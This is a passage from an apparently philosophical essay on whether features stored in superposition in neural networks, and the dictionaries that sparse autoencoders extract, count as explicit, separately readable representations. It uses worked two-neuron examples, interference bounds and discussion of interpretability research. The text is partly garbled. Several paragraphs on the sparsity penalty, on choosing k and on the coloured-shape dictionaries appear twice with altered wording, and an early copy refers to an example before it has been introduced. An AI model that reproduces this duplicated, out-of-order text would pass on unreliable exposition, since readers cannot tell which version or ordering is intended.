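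| French 2, law 1 | 2.12 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| French 3, law 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 3 | 1 |
| French 2, law 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |

Raising French from 2 to 3 changes both neurons, but the reading for law stays at exactly 1. The features share both neurons, and neither can be read from one neuron alone. For example, the first neuron's activation of 2.12 when French is 2 and law is 1 would be the same if French were 1 and law were 2, or if French were 3 and law were 0. So this code completely fails the test of spatial distinctness, but it passes the tests of separate readability and separate alterability with no interference.

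A stereo FM station broadcasts the sum and difference of the left and right channels, and the receiver adds and subtracts these to get the two channels back. Similarly, in the example, the first neuron carries the sum of the two features and the second carries their difference, both scaled by 0.71.

Whether a feature has a selective causal role depends on the next layer. If a neuron there has the weights (0.71, 0.71), French contributes 2 to its input and law contributes 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0. Law is present in the vector but has no effect on this neuron. A neuron with the weights (1, 0) receives 1.41 from French and 0.71 from law, so both affect it. The same activation vector can therefore have features with separate causal roles in one network and not in another.

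This also bears on the idea that only the complete vector causes anything. The neuron with the weights (0.71, 0.71) takes input from both neurons of the layer, but its total input would be the same if law were absent or ten times as strong, and would change if French did. That seems to be all we ordinarily mean when we say that Clouseau reasoned from the hotel and not from the train.

Separate places don't guarantee separate roles either. If the first neuron represents French, the second represents law, and every neuron in the next layer has the weights (1, 1), then nothing after that point can respond to French without responding equally to law.

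Unique decomposition is harder to judge because it depends on what we hold fixed. Given the two directions, only one pair of values produces (2.12, 0.71). Without the directions, Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint applies, and the state can be decomposed in infinitely many other ways. With more features than neurons, even a complete list of directions may not be enough to determine the values. If three directions are evenly spaced around a circle, all three features at equal strength add up to (0, 0), the same state as when none is present. Anyone decoding the state would have to assume that only a few features are active at once. Whether anything in a trained network favours one list of directions over others is a separate question.

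The example also shows that Markman and Dietrich's point about dot products is only partly right. The vector for the passage with French at 2 and law at 1 has a dot product of 4 with the vector for a passage with French at 1 and law at 2, and also with the vector for one with French at 2 and law at 0. Yet the passage differs from the first of these in both features and from the second only in law, so comparing whole vectors does lose the parts. But a system that takes dot products with the two feature directions can find exactly where the passages differ. Language models work on vectors throughout and are good at antonyms. The parts make precise contributions to the state without being localisable, a combination that Markman and Dietrich don't consider.

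Steiner's definition doesn't settle whether French and law are physically distinct. Steiner allows two vehicles to share some of their neurons, and even allows every part of one vehicle to belong to some other vehicle as well. But two vehicles can't consist of exactly the same active neurons, because then nothing physical would distinguish them. French and law do consist of the same two active neurons. They are still physically distinguishable when they occur separately, because French gives the two neurons equal activations and law gives them opposite ones. When both are present, only the mixture of the two patterns can be observed. However, Steiner also mentions connections to other parts of the system as a way to tell vehicles apart, and the next layer's weights can do that even for a mixture. The answer depends on whether the parts of the system that read a vehicle help to make it distinct,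 or whether it has to be distinct before anything reads it.

### Is a separate place a reasonable demand?

One reason to require a separate place for each token is that we can then count tokens without interpreting them, just as we can count the marks on a page without knowing the language. If someone told us that one mark was two words, we would want to know what made them two. O'Brien and Opie need tokens to be countable in this way because they want the character of an explicit representation to depend on the vehicle itself, not on what the rest of the brain does with it. A direction doesn't help them much, since it matters only to something that responds to it.

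A more practical reason is that damage to one neuron can change both features. Destroying the second neuron changes the state (2.12, 0.71) to (2.12, 0). Both readings are then 1.5, so French has fallen from 2 and law has risen from 1. If each feature had its own neuron, destroying the one for law would have left French unchanged. In the rotated code, the features are separately alterable only if whoever makes the change can adjust both neurons together, in the right proportion.

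Something similar can happen in normal operation, because many layers set negative activations to zero. If French is 1 and law is 2, the neurons' activations should be (2.12, −0.71). Setting the negative value to zero gives (2.12, 0), and both readings are again 1.5. Because the network performs a physical operation on each neuron separately, the neurons in such a layer are more than just one set of axes among many. If a code spreads features over several neurons, those features must still be readable after that operation.

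However, some parts of a network have no such cut-off, and there an engineer could give each feature its own neuron without changing any of the network's outputs. The engineer would make matching changes to all the weights into and out of the layer. For example, (2.12, 0.71) would become (2, 1), and the weights of the neuron that reads French would change from (0.71, 0.71) to (1, 0), so that neuron would still receive 2. It would be strange if this change gave the network explicit representations that it had lacked before.

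O'Brien and Opie might accept that result. They already deny that a digital simulation of a neural network would have the conscious experience of a real one, even though both do the same computation. But only someone who cares about vehicles for a reason unconnected with what the vehicles do can give this reply. It wouldn't help a philosopher who wants explicit tokens in order to explain reasoning or behaviour.

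Steiner reports that neuroscientists reject the idea of a neuron, or a stable group of neurons, that represents only one thing. If they are right, requiring strict spatial distinctness would rule out explicit representations in brains as well as in artificial networks, so this requirement couldn't distinguish the two.

Clapin's example of a recording also suggests that explicit representations need not be spatially distinct. Every stretch of a vinyl groove carries the sound of all the instruments playing at that moment, and Clapin thinks we should still say that the record represents the music explicitly. The example is weaker evidence for separate tokens of each instrument, because the shape of the groove doesn't determine which part of the sound came from the violins, and the listener needs to know what violins sound like. Stereo radio is a better example of separate tokens, because a simple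 circuit recovers both channels.

It makes sense to ask whether tokens are spatially distinct when we want to know what a local injury will destroy, or when a theory treats physical vehicles as important in themselves. As a general condition on tokens, spatial distinctness seems too strong. Two items can have separate effects even if they share every neuron, and being on separate neurons doesn't guarantee that they can. Ramsey and colleagues didn't require spatial distinctness, so a network can't fail their standard just because its features share neurons.

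### Are feature directions explicit in Dennett's sense?

Lewis Smith thinks much of a network's knowledge may be tacit, but still classes feature directions with spreadsheet cells and written formulas, which are explicit in Dennett's sense.

Dennett's definition supports this claim about directions if we apply it to the activity along a direction at a particular moment. A direction by itself is a line in an abstract space, not a token, but the activity along it while the network processes, say, a French recipe could be one. That activity is physical and has a meaning under an interpretation, and it is in a functionally relevant place if later layers depend on it. The definition also requires a mechanism for "reading or parsing" the object, and a neuron whose weights line up with the direction can do this. If only an outside classifier added by a researcher can read the direction, the network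 has no such mechanism, and Dennett's definition doesn't apply.

Arguing against O'Brien and Opie, Clapin pointed out that Dennett didn't require each explicit representation to have only one meaning, and that Dennett mentioned maps and diagrams as well as sentences. One line on a map can mark both a river and a national border.

The definition may be too broad to give Smith much support. Clapin argued that a network's weights also satisfy it, because they are a physical structure between input and output, they belong to a system of possible settings, and the network reads them whenever activity passes through. If that is right, everything a network has learned is explicit, and Smith's contrast with tacit knowledge disappears. One could reply that running activity through weights isn't reading them, just as running a calculator isn't reading its circuit diagram. But that reply needs a definition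 of "reading", which raises Kirsh and Clark's questions about use again.

Dennett himself seems to have put patterns of activation in another category. In a commentary on O'Brien and Opie, he and C. F. Westbury described "transient tacit representations", which a system can use only while it is in a particular state, and said that stable patterns in connectionist networks were presumably of this kind. For example, while a calculator is set to degrees rather than radians, it treats 90 as a right angle without consulting a rule to that effect.

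Dennett and Westbury were writing about whole patterns, before anyone had extracted long lists of directions from large networks, so this doesn't settle Smith's claim. But it does suggest a difficulty. Activity along the French direction could be like the sign at the swimming pool, a record that other parts of the network read, or like the calculator's switch, putting the model into a state in which it writes French. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge direction, Claude kept mentioning the bridge, which fits either description.

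Clark's measure of explicitness offers a way to decide between them. Suppose the same activity helps a model continue a passage in French, name the language when asked, and choose a suitable dictionary. Several processes are then using one item for different purposes, so it looks much more like a record than a switch. Smith is therefore probably right about directions that many later parts of a network read, but the case is weaker for a direction with only one kind of effect. Being explicit in Dennett's sense doesn't settle whether a feature passes the tests of unique decomposition or separate alterability.

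Smith's point about tacit knowledge doesn't depend on how this turns out. Suppose a network has a direction for Arabic. The direction might respond only to the letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might respond to grammar too. In both cases the network has an explicit token for the conclusion that the text is Arabic, but the knowledge of Arabic is in the circuits that reach the conclusion. Smith's other example is AlphaZero, a chess program that chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. The program presumably has a state that represents its choice of one move over another, but if it made the choice because a long search favoured that move, it may have no state that represents the reason.

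## How much do features that share neurons interfere with one another?

The two features in the rotated example shared both of their neurons and didn't interfere at all, because their directions were at right angles. A layer with more features than neurons can't keep every pair at right angles, so some readings will pick up traces of other features. How much this matters depends on how far the directions overlap, how many features are active together, and what does the reading. It bears on two of the five tests, separate readability and unique decomposition. For now, assume that someone has given us the correct list of directions. (Whether a trained network has one correct list is a harder question.)

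### Signal and cross-talk

Suppose a layer has m neurons and represents n features. Let f be the list of the features' values, and let W be a table with one column for each feature, containing that feature's direction. The activation vector h is then

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Each feature adds its own direction, scaled by its value, and the layer holds only the total. To read the first feature, we take the dot product of h with w₁. If all the directions have length 1, this gives

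w₁ · h = f₁ + f₂(w₁ · w₂) + f₃(w₁ · w₃) + …

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call f₁ the signal and everything after it cross-talk. The overlap of two directions is their dot product, which is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. Each other feature's cross-talk is its value multiplied by its direction's overlap with w₁, so an inactive feature causes none, however large the overlap.

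A result from 1974, the Welch bound, limits how small the overlaps can be. Among n directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap, ignoring its sign, of at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this bound is √(9,000 / 9,999,000), or about 0.03. It holds because the squared overlaps between n features in m dimensions, counting each pair in both orders, must add up to at least n(n − m)/m, which is 90,000 here. Dividing that total evenly among almost 100 million ordered pairs gives about 0.0009 each, and the square root of that is 0.03.

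Adding more features hardly raises the bound. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives the approximation 1/√m for n features in m dimensions when n is large. A million features in 1,000 dimensions would therefore raise the bound only to 0.032, though a million directions can't be arranged evenly enough to reach it.

Even overlaps of 0.03 add up when many features are active. Suppose 20 other features are active at strength 1, each as likely to add to a reading as to subtract from it. Their contributions partly cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of their number, so here it is about 0.03 × √20, or 0.13. A feature with a value of 1 will usually read between about 0.87 and 1.13, and an inactive feature will usually read within 0.13 of zero.

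In the worst case, none of the interference cancels. If all 20 contributions push an inactive feature's reading up, it reaches 0.6. If the other 19 active features all push an active feature's reading down, it falls to 0.43. The inactive feature would then have the higher reading, so no cut-off could separate active features from inactive ones.

Some errors occur even in the typical case, because there are so many inactive features to misread. If the 10,000 directions are random, and so spread slightly less evenly than the bound allows, the typical cross-talk is 0.14. With a cut-off at 0.5, active features would almost always be read correctly, but about two of the 9,980 inactive ones would read as active on any given input. Vompa (2026), *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, treats these two kinds of error separately and gives a formula for the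 width that keeps both rare. In this example, about 2,100 dimensions are enough for all 10,000 readings to be within 0.5 of the truth with 95 per cent probability. Roughly doubling the width therefore almost eliminates the false positives, while the layer still has nearly five times as many features as neurons.

### Two features on one neuron

The smallest case of superposition has two features and one neuron. Suppose French has the direction 1 and law has the direction −1, so that the neuron's activation is French minus law. The two directions have an overlap of −1, the most extreme possible. But if features are never negative, a rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can still separate them. Applying it to the activation gives the reading for French, and applying it to the activation with the sign reversed gives the reading for law.

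These readings are exactly right when at most one feature is present. When both have a value of 1, the activation is 0, so both read as absent. If French is 3 and law is 1, the activation is 2, the same as if French were 2 and law were absent.

This goes wrong less often when the features are sparser. If each is present in 1 per cent of texts, independently of the other, both are present in one text in 10,000. By Shi and colleagues' calculation, the rectified readings then account for 99 per cent of the variation in each feature. Without the rectifier, a reader can account for at most half, however rare the features are, because any reading that goes up with French must go down with law. If the features take values of 0 and 1, giving French the whole neuron and dropping law would produce 50 times as much squared error on average as the rectified readings do.

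Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size, varying how sparse the two features were and how much the less important one mattered. Depending on these settings, training either assigned the neuron to one feature and dropped the other, or put the two features in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. They also worked out why training favored negative overlaps. When only one feature is active, the rectifier removes negative cross-talk completely, so it causes no error. Adding a small negative constant to each reading before the rectifier can remove weak positive cross-talk too, but it also lowers the readings of active features.

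### Three directions in a plane

The directions for French, law and recipe in the earlier example are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an overlap of −0.5. As a result, rectified dot products give an exact reading when one feature is active but halve both readings when two are active. A better decoder could look for the smallest set of features, with no negative strengths, that adds up to the activation vector.

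| Present | Activation vector | Rectified dot products | Smallest set that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| French 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | French 1 | French 1 |
| Law 1, recipe 1 | (−0.71, −0.71) | law 0.5, recipe 0.5 | law 1, recipe 1 |
| French 2, law 1, recipe 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | French 1 | French 1 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | nothing | nothing |
| None | (0, 0) | nothing | nothing |

The cleverer reader is right whenever at most two features are present. In the row with law and recipe, the physical state determines which features are present, given the three directions, but a simple reading of each feature doesn't recover them. So the features pass the test of unique decomposition but not the test of separate readability.

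With three features present, both readers fail, and any other reader would too, because adding the same amount to all three values doesn't change the activation vector. French at 2 with the other two at 1 is therefore physically the same state as French at 1 alone. Shi and colleagues note that the state with all three features equally active "collides with the empty one".

This collision is a problem for anyone who says that French, law and recipe each have a distinct token. Identical physical states must contain the same tokens, so the layer can't contain three tokens when all three features are present and none when the text is blank. Writing doesn't have this problem, because adding a third word to a page doesn't erase the other two. Even if the tokens were there but cancelled, as two sound waves can cancel and leave silence, nothing later in the network could respond to them, and the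 only evidence of them would be in earlier layers.

The collision does less damage if the network never meets a text that is in French, about law and also a recipe, because every state it actually enters then has a single decomposition. The claim about tokens then needs a condition. Activity along the French direction is a token of "this text is in French" as long as the law and recipe features aren't both active. Such conditions are common in engineering. A computer's memory cell, for example, represents 0 or 1 only while its voltage stays out of the range between them. But that condition concerns the cell itself, whereas the condition on French concerns law and recipe, so there is already a limited kind of dependence between the tokens.

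### When is a decomposition unique?

In a plane with three directions, the trouble starts at three active features. In larger spaces it generally starts much later, and there is a simple rule for where uniqueness is certain. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, and a vector is the sum of k of them with suitable strengths, then no other set of k or fewer can produce the same vector, provided that

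k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

To see why, suppose two different sets of k features produced the same vector. Subtracting one sum from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. In that combination, the other directions must cancel the one with the largest strength. Each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so there must be at least 1/μ of them.

With an overlap of 0.03, 1/μ is just over 33, and the rule guarantees uniqueness for up to 17 active features. Two sets of 17 contain at most 34 directions between them, and the other 33 could cancel at most 99 per cent of the largest. The 20 active features in the earlier example are just outside the guarantee. The limit of 17 assumes that the overlaps are as even as the Welch bound allows. If the directions were random, 10,000 of them would form about 50 million pairs, and the largest overlap would be nearly 0.18, which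 reduces the guarantee to three features.

In the small cases, the rule guarantees uniqueness for only one active feature in the plane and for none on the single neuron. The earlier readers did better because they relied on values being nonnegative. If values could be negative, an activation of 1 on the single neuron could mean French at 1 or law at −1.

Tropp (2010), in *The Sparsity Gap*, traces the history of this guarantee and explains why no better one holds in general. The counterexample comes from signal processing. A signal 1,024 moments long can be described as a sum of clicks, each lasting one moment, or as a sum of pure tones. A train of 32 evenly spaced clicks is exactly the same signal as a sum of 32 evenly spaced tones, so nothing in the signal makes one description correct rather than the other.

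But such coincidences require very particular strengths and spacings. Tropp proves that if the strengths vary continuously and at random, an alternative decomposition that shares none of the same directions must use many more of them. For 20 active features with overlaps of at most 0.03, the alternative would need at least 130 directions. In Tropp's view, such results confer "a certain degree of legitimacy" on the particular directions in a sparse decomposition.

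This partly answers Fodor and McLaughlin, who complained that a vector has no unique set of components. Given a list of directions, a state built from a few of them almost always has only one short decomposition. For a single vector taken alone, the preference for short decompositions does come from the observer. But if the network's inputs have few features each, and training shaped the weights around that fact, then sparsity is a fact about the network's situation. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) requires, in its definition of a linear representation, that few features be active at once and that the table W be regular enough for their values to be recoverable.

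### One-step readers and searching readers

The uniqueness results show that the vector contains the information, but not that a network can extract it. A neuron in the next layer takes one dot product and applies a rectifier or a similar function, while finding the smallest set of features that could produce the vector requires considering the features together.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. *Linear representation* means that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value (h = Wf). *Linear accessibility* means that, for each feature, a dot product with a fixed direction recovers the feature's value to within a small error.

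A feature's reading direction can differ from its writing direction. Suppose a network writes French along (1, 0) and law along (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. Reading French along (1, −0.75) gives 1 for French and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for law, so law doesn't interfere with the reading of French. Cross-talk depends on the overlap between one feature's reading direction and another's writing direction. When there are more features than dimensions, no choice of reading directions removes all of it. Garg and colleagues show that a feature's two directions can be almost at right angles. This complicates the idea that a feature's vehicle is the activity along "its" direction, since it may have two.

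Garg and colleagues then show that for one fixed set of dot products to read every combination of k active features accurately, a layer's width must grow almost with the square of k. The Welch bound partly explains why. In the worst case, cross-talk is k times the overlap, so twice as many active features need overlaps half as large, which takes about four times the width. Garg and colleagues also prove that using separate reading directions doesn't avoid this requirement. A reader that searches for a sparse solution needs a width that grows only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. For both kinds of reader, the required width at a fixed k grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible features, so that number can be enormous.

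Adding a rectifier to the dot product doesn't improve the worst case. In the example with one neuron, the rectifier greatly improved average accuracy over sparse inputs, but it still failed on the one combination that caused trouble. Vompa's more favorable result is also about typical inputs. If the directions are random and errors may rarely exceed the limit, ordinary dot products need a width proportional to k, again up to a logarithmic factor.

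So features in superposition can pass the test of separate readability for most inputs, but the strict version, which requires a correct reading whatever the values of the other features, needs a much wider layer. A reader that searches for the combination of features that best explains the whole vector doesn't help a feature pass, because its reading of French depends on its readings of law, recipe and every other feature. The search also takes many steps, which conflicts with Kirsh's condition that reading a symbol takes constant time.

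However, a network has many layers and could do some searching itself. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can carry out one kind of step-by-step search for sparse solutions. Transformers could therefore pack features too densely for a single dot product to read. These features would be in the vector, but the network would have to unpack them before using them. In Dennett's terms, they would be closer to potentially explicit information than to explicit information.

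### Storing features and computing with them

A network usually reads features in order to compute something else. For example, a network that has detected French and detected law may need a new feature for French law. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) compares the resources needed to store features with those needed to compute new ones when all of them are in superposition. Its main example is a network that must compute many pairwise ANDs, such as "French and law" or "law and recipe", with at most a few inputs active at once.

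The number of neurons needed to store features grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Computing new features requires many more neurons, and that number grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of new features. Ignoring constant factors, storing 10,000 features takes about 13 neurons, while computing them takes at least about 360. The number of features that a layer can compute therefore grows no faster than roughly the square of its number of neurons.

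The limit follows from a counting argument. If one architecture must be able to compute any list of ANDs, depending on its weights, then the weights must specify which list. Specifying a list of 10,000 ANDs takes a certain number of bits, and a network with too few weights can't store them. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit. It sends each input into channels for particular outputs, and the channels share neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that the limit applies to a network that must be able to handle any such list. A single fixed task can require far fewer weights.

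A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, but if each token must have its own effect, the weights limit how many tokens there can be. Counting directions therefore overstates how many tokens the layer could usefully have. For the same reason, the test of selective causal role is harder to pass than the test of readability.

Being able to read a feature from a network also doesn't show that the network has a token for it. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Kaarel Hänni and others, who showed that suitable random networks, without any training, contain every pairwise AND of their inputs in a form that a well-chosen dot product can read. We wouldn't say that such a network has a token for "French and law", because nothing in it uses that combination.

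Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each input. It had fewer neurons than inputs, and it learned to compute with shared neurons. Some neurons raised an output that they shouldn't have affected, and others lowered it below zero, where the rectifier removed the error. So at least in a small network, training can produce weights that suppress interference as well as weights that tolerate it.

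### When overlap helps

Interference looks like a nuisance when features occur independently, as in most of the experiments by Elhage and colleagues. But features of real text are not independent, and interference between features that tend to occur together can help. Documents that mention Christmas tend to mention December, so if the two directions overlap, cross-talk from December raises the reading for Christmas when Christmas is more likely to be present.

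Suppose Christmas and December share one neuron, each with a weight of 0.71. If both words occur, the activation is 1.41, and reading it with a weight of 0.71 gives the correct value of 1 for Christmas, though half of that comes from December. If only December occurs, the readout for Christmas is still 0.5, which is a false alarm. Subtracting 0.5 before the rectifier removes the false alarm, but it also lowers the readout for Christmas to 0.5 when both words occur and to 0 when Christmas occurs alone, so Christmas is detected only when December also occurs.

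Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, looked for this effect in a setting where they knew the true features. They divided a large collection of Wikipedia text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and checked each block for 10,000 common words. Each word was a feature, with a value of 1 if it appeared in the block and 0 if it didn't. They then trained networks like those of Elhage and colleagues on 1.6 million of these lists of values, to compress each list into at most about 1,000 numbers and reconstruct it. The features were as clearly defined as artificial ones, but they occurred together in the patterns of real text.

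The trained networks benefited from overlap. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network's reading for it was about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81 per cent of the test blocks that contained "Christmas", the other words made the reading more accurate. The benefit was even clearer for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members. The network reconstructed these words fairly well in context, accounting for over half of the variation in each, but hardly at all when they appeared alone. When the related words occurred without "Beatles", the rectifier and a negative constant usually prevented a false positive.

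The months of the year formed a circle, with neighbouring months close together, because blocks that mention January mention February more often than August. No two months were at right angles, yet dot products without a rectifier explained 98 per cent of the variation in them. In a network with 800 neurons, dot products alone could read the 522 most frequent words fairly well, and another 4,073 words needed a rectifier.

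One reason for these arrangements is that they keep weights small. If two words share a neuron with a weight of 0.71 each, their total squared weight is half what it would be with weights of 1, and many networks are trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Prieto and colleagues found that words with related meanings clustered together when the layer was narrow. The clusters faded as the layer got wider, but came back when the researchers added weight decay.

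### Noise or dependence?

If interference is only noise, superposition is little threat to the idea that features are separate tokens, just as two radio stations remain separate when one is faintly audible behind the other. Each feature makes its own contribution to the vector. Other features make that contribution slightly harder to read, and a wider layer or a better filter would make it clearer.

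Helpful overlap is harder to dismiss. When the network reads "Christmas" correctly, much of the reading comes from December and other seasonal words, so it isn't clear that the state it reads belongs to Christmas alone. Training is unlikely to remove this overlap, which exists because it lowers the error. The good average scores can also hide how much the features depend on one another. A dot product may capture 98 per cent of the variation in ordinary text partly because ordinary text contains few surprises. Vompa's example of a surprise is "Christmas in July", which a readout that relies on the words that usually appear with "Christmas" would probably miss. In this network, "Christmas" therefore fails the strict test of separate readability.

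One reply is that a reader can use context without the tokens depending on it. People can make out a smudged word from the rest of the sentence, and the smudge is still a separate mark on the page. This seems right, since "Beatles" still adds something in a block full of Beatles words and can raise the reading above the cut-off. But it has almost no effect in a block about something else. Ramsey and colleagues allowed beliefs to depend on background knowledge, but not to have effects only when particular other beliefs are active at the same time.

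The noise view still describes unrelated features well, and most pairs of features in a large model are probably unrelated. It also fits wide layers better than narrow ones. In the experiments by Prieto and colleagues, the features for the months moved closer to right angles with one another as the layer grew wider, though those for Roman numerals still overlapped. These networks only had to reproduce a list of words, whereas a language model has to predict what comes next, which may require it to keep the features for Christmas and December more distinct. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out some of the complexity of language models, though clusters and circles of related features appear in language models too.

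Features are therefore likely to depend on one another most when they are fairly rare and usually appear together. For example, a narrow layer seems to represent the Beatles and their four surnames with something closer to one shared item for the whole band, plus a small adjustment for each name, than to five separate tokens.

An older rule adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths to the squared error, where λ is a constant the researcher chooses. In the example, the best strength for French or law is then its true value minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ at 0.5, French gets 4.75 and law gets 0.75. With λ at 2, French gets 4 and law gets 0. So whether law appears in the dictionary's description of this text depends on the researcher's choice of λ, although the network is in the same state either way.

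Reconstruction accuracy can't settle which setting is right, because enough active entries can reproduce any vector perfectly with almost any set of directions. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, complain that researchers have no principled justification for their choice of k, the number of active entries.

When each picture contains one coloured shape, both dictionaries are perfectly accurate, but the nine combinations are sparser. Either sparsity rule will therefore favour the combinations if the dictionary has room for them, even though this network built the vector from a colour and a shape.

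The combinations do worse on pictures with more than one shape. Suppose a picture contains a blue square and a red circle, and the network adds up all four directions. With the six-entry dictionary, there is one way to describe the sum: blue, red, square and circle are all present. With the nine-entry dictionary, there are two, because a blue square and a red circle add up to the same vector as a blue circle and a red square. The nine-entry dictionary therefore draws a distinction that the activation vector doesn't contain. So the two dictionaries aren't equally good descriptions of this network, but pictures of single shapes don't reveal the difference.

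### What happens as dictionaries grow

Real dictionaries do change in this way.

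## Does the list of features belong to the network or to the method that finds it?

Given the right list of directions, there is usually only one way to write an activation vector with few active features as a combination of a few directions. But nobody has the right list for a trained language model. Researchers learn a list from the activations, mostly with sparse autoencoders, and the result depends on the size of the dictionary, the sparsity setting and even the random numbers used to start training. If the network had physically distinct representations of French and law, one might expect every competent search to find them. The disagreement between lists makes it look as if the method put the features there.

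### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct an activation vector using only a few dictionary entries. Each entry has a direction and a separate set of reading weights. The *encoder* computes each entry's strength by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the entry's reading weights, adding a constant and replacing any negative result with zero. A *sparsity rule* keeps most of the strengths at zero. The *decoder* multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights and directions to bring this sum closer to the original vector. Nobody specifies the features in advance. People, or other language models, name the entries afterwards by looking at the texts on which they are active.

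Suppose a dictionary has three entries, French (0.6, 0.8), law (0.8, −0.6) and recipe (−1, 0), and each entry's reading weights are the same as its direction. The activation vector (3.8, 3.4) gives French a strength of 5 and law a strength of 1. Recipe gets −3.8, which becomes 0. The decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (3.8, 3.4), which matches the original vector exactly. If the sparsity rule allows only one active entry, French stays, the copy is (3, 4), and the squared error is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

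Researchers call that rule top-k because it keeps the k strongest entries and sets the others to zero. An older rule penalizes strength by adding a constant λ times the sum of the strengths to the squared error. In the example, the best strength for French or law is then its true value minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. Raising λ from 0.5 to 2 lowers French from 4.75 to 4 and law from 0.75 to zero. So the researcher's choice of λ determines whether the dictionary assigns law any strength in this text, although the network's state is the same.

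Reconstruction accuracy can't show which setting is right, because enough active entries can reconstruct any vector perfectly, almost regardless of their directions. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of k, the number of active entries, has no principled justification.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the penalty version to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors. One of the model's neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, but the typical dictionary entry seemed to have a single meaning. In 2024, Adly Templeton and others at Anthropic did the same for a commercial model, Claude 3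 Sonnet, which produced the 34-million-entry dictionary and the Golden Gate Bridge direction.

Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak method because they worried that a more thorough search might find features in the activations that the model itself cannot read. An encoder that takes one dot product per entry has roughly the reading power of the network's next layer, so the network can probably read whatever the encoder can. They also didn't use the entries' effects on the model's output in training, so they could later use those effects as an independent check. They took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are only "a convenient post-hoc description", though they thought that finding similar features in different models counted in favour of the first view.

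### Changing the axes and changing the list

The neurons are only one possible set of axes for an activation vector. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several features even when the feature directions are at right angles, as French and law were in the two-neuron example. So a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is not evidence that the analysis created the features. It may only show that the neurons are the wrong axes for listing them.

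In some parts of a network, the neurons do have a special role. Paulo and Belrose (2025) mention in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that when a layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, reordering the neurons doesn't change the layer's computation. If the function is a rectifier, neither does multiplying a neuron's input by a positive number and dividing its output by the same number. Rotating the axes, however, would generally change what the layer computes.

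But language models also have a *residual stream*, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Almost nothing there acts on single coordinates, so its axes have no special role, and there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. Most of the dictionaries in the studies below describe the residual stream.

Changing the dictionary is a more serious matter, because it can replace the features themselves. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with an example that they credit to Lewis Smith. A network represents coloured shapes, using three directions for red, green and blue and three for circle, square and triangle. A small dictionary might have those six entries. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If the six directions are at right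 angles and all values are 1, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

| | Six parts | Nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Active entries for a blue square | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of strengths for a blue square | 2 | 1.41 |
| Error in copying a blue square | 0 | 0 |
| Blue with no shape | 1 active entry | no exact copy |

The strength is 1.41 because the "blue square" entry has a direction of length 1, while the blue and square directions add up to a vector of length √2. On pictures that contain one coloured shape each, both dictionaries are perfectly accurate, but the one with nine combinations is sparser. A sparsity penalty will therefore favour the combinations if the dictionary has room for them, even though this network built the vector from a colour and a shape.

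The nine-entry dictionary of combinations does worse on pictures with more than one shape. Suppose a picture contains a blue square and a red circle, and the network adds up all four directions. The six-entry dictionary describes the resulting vector in one way, as blue, red, square and circle. The nine-entry dictionary can describe it as a blue square and a red circle or as a blue circle and a red square, because both pairs add up to the same vector. It draws a distinction that the activation vector doesn't contain. So the two dictionaries aren't equally good descriptions of this network, but the difference only shows up when a picture has more than one shape.

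### What happens as dictionaries grow

Real dictionaries also change their entries as they grow. Bricken and colleagues found a single entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, it was replaced by three entries, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate entries for lower-case and capital "L" at the start of a text token in a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 model. They don't regard this as a fault, because either one entry for "L" or two might be useful, depending on the purpose.

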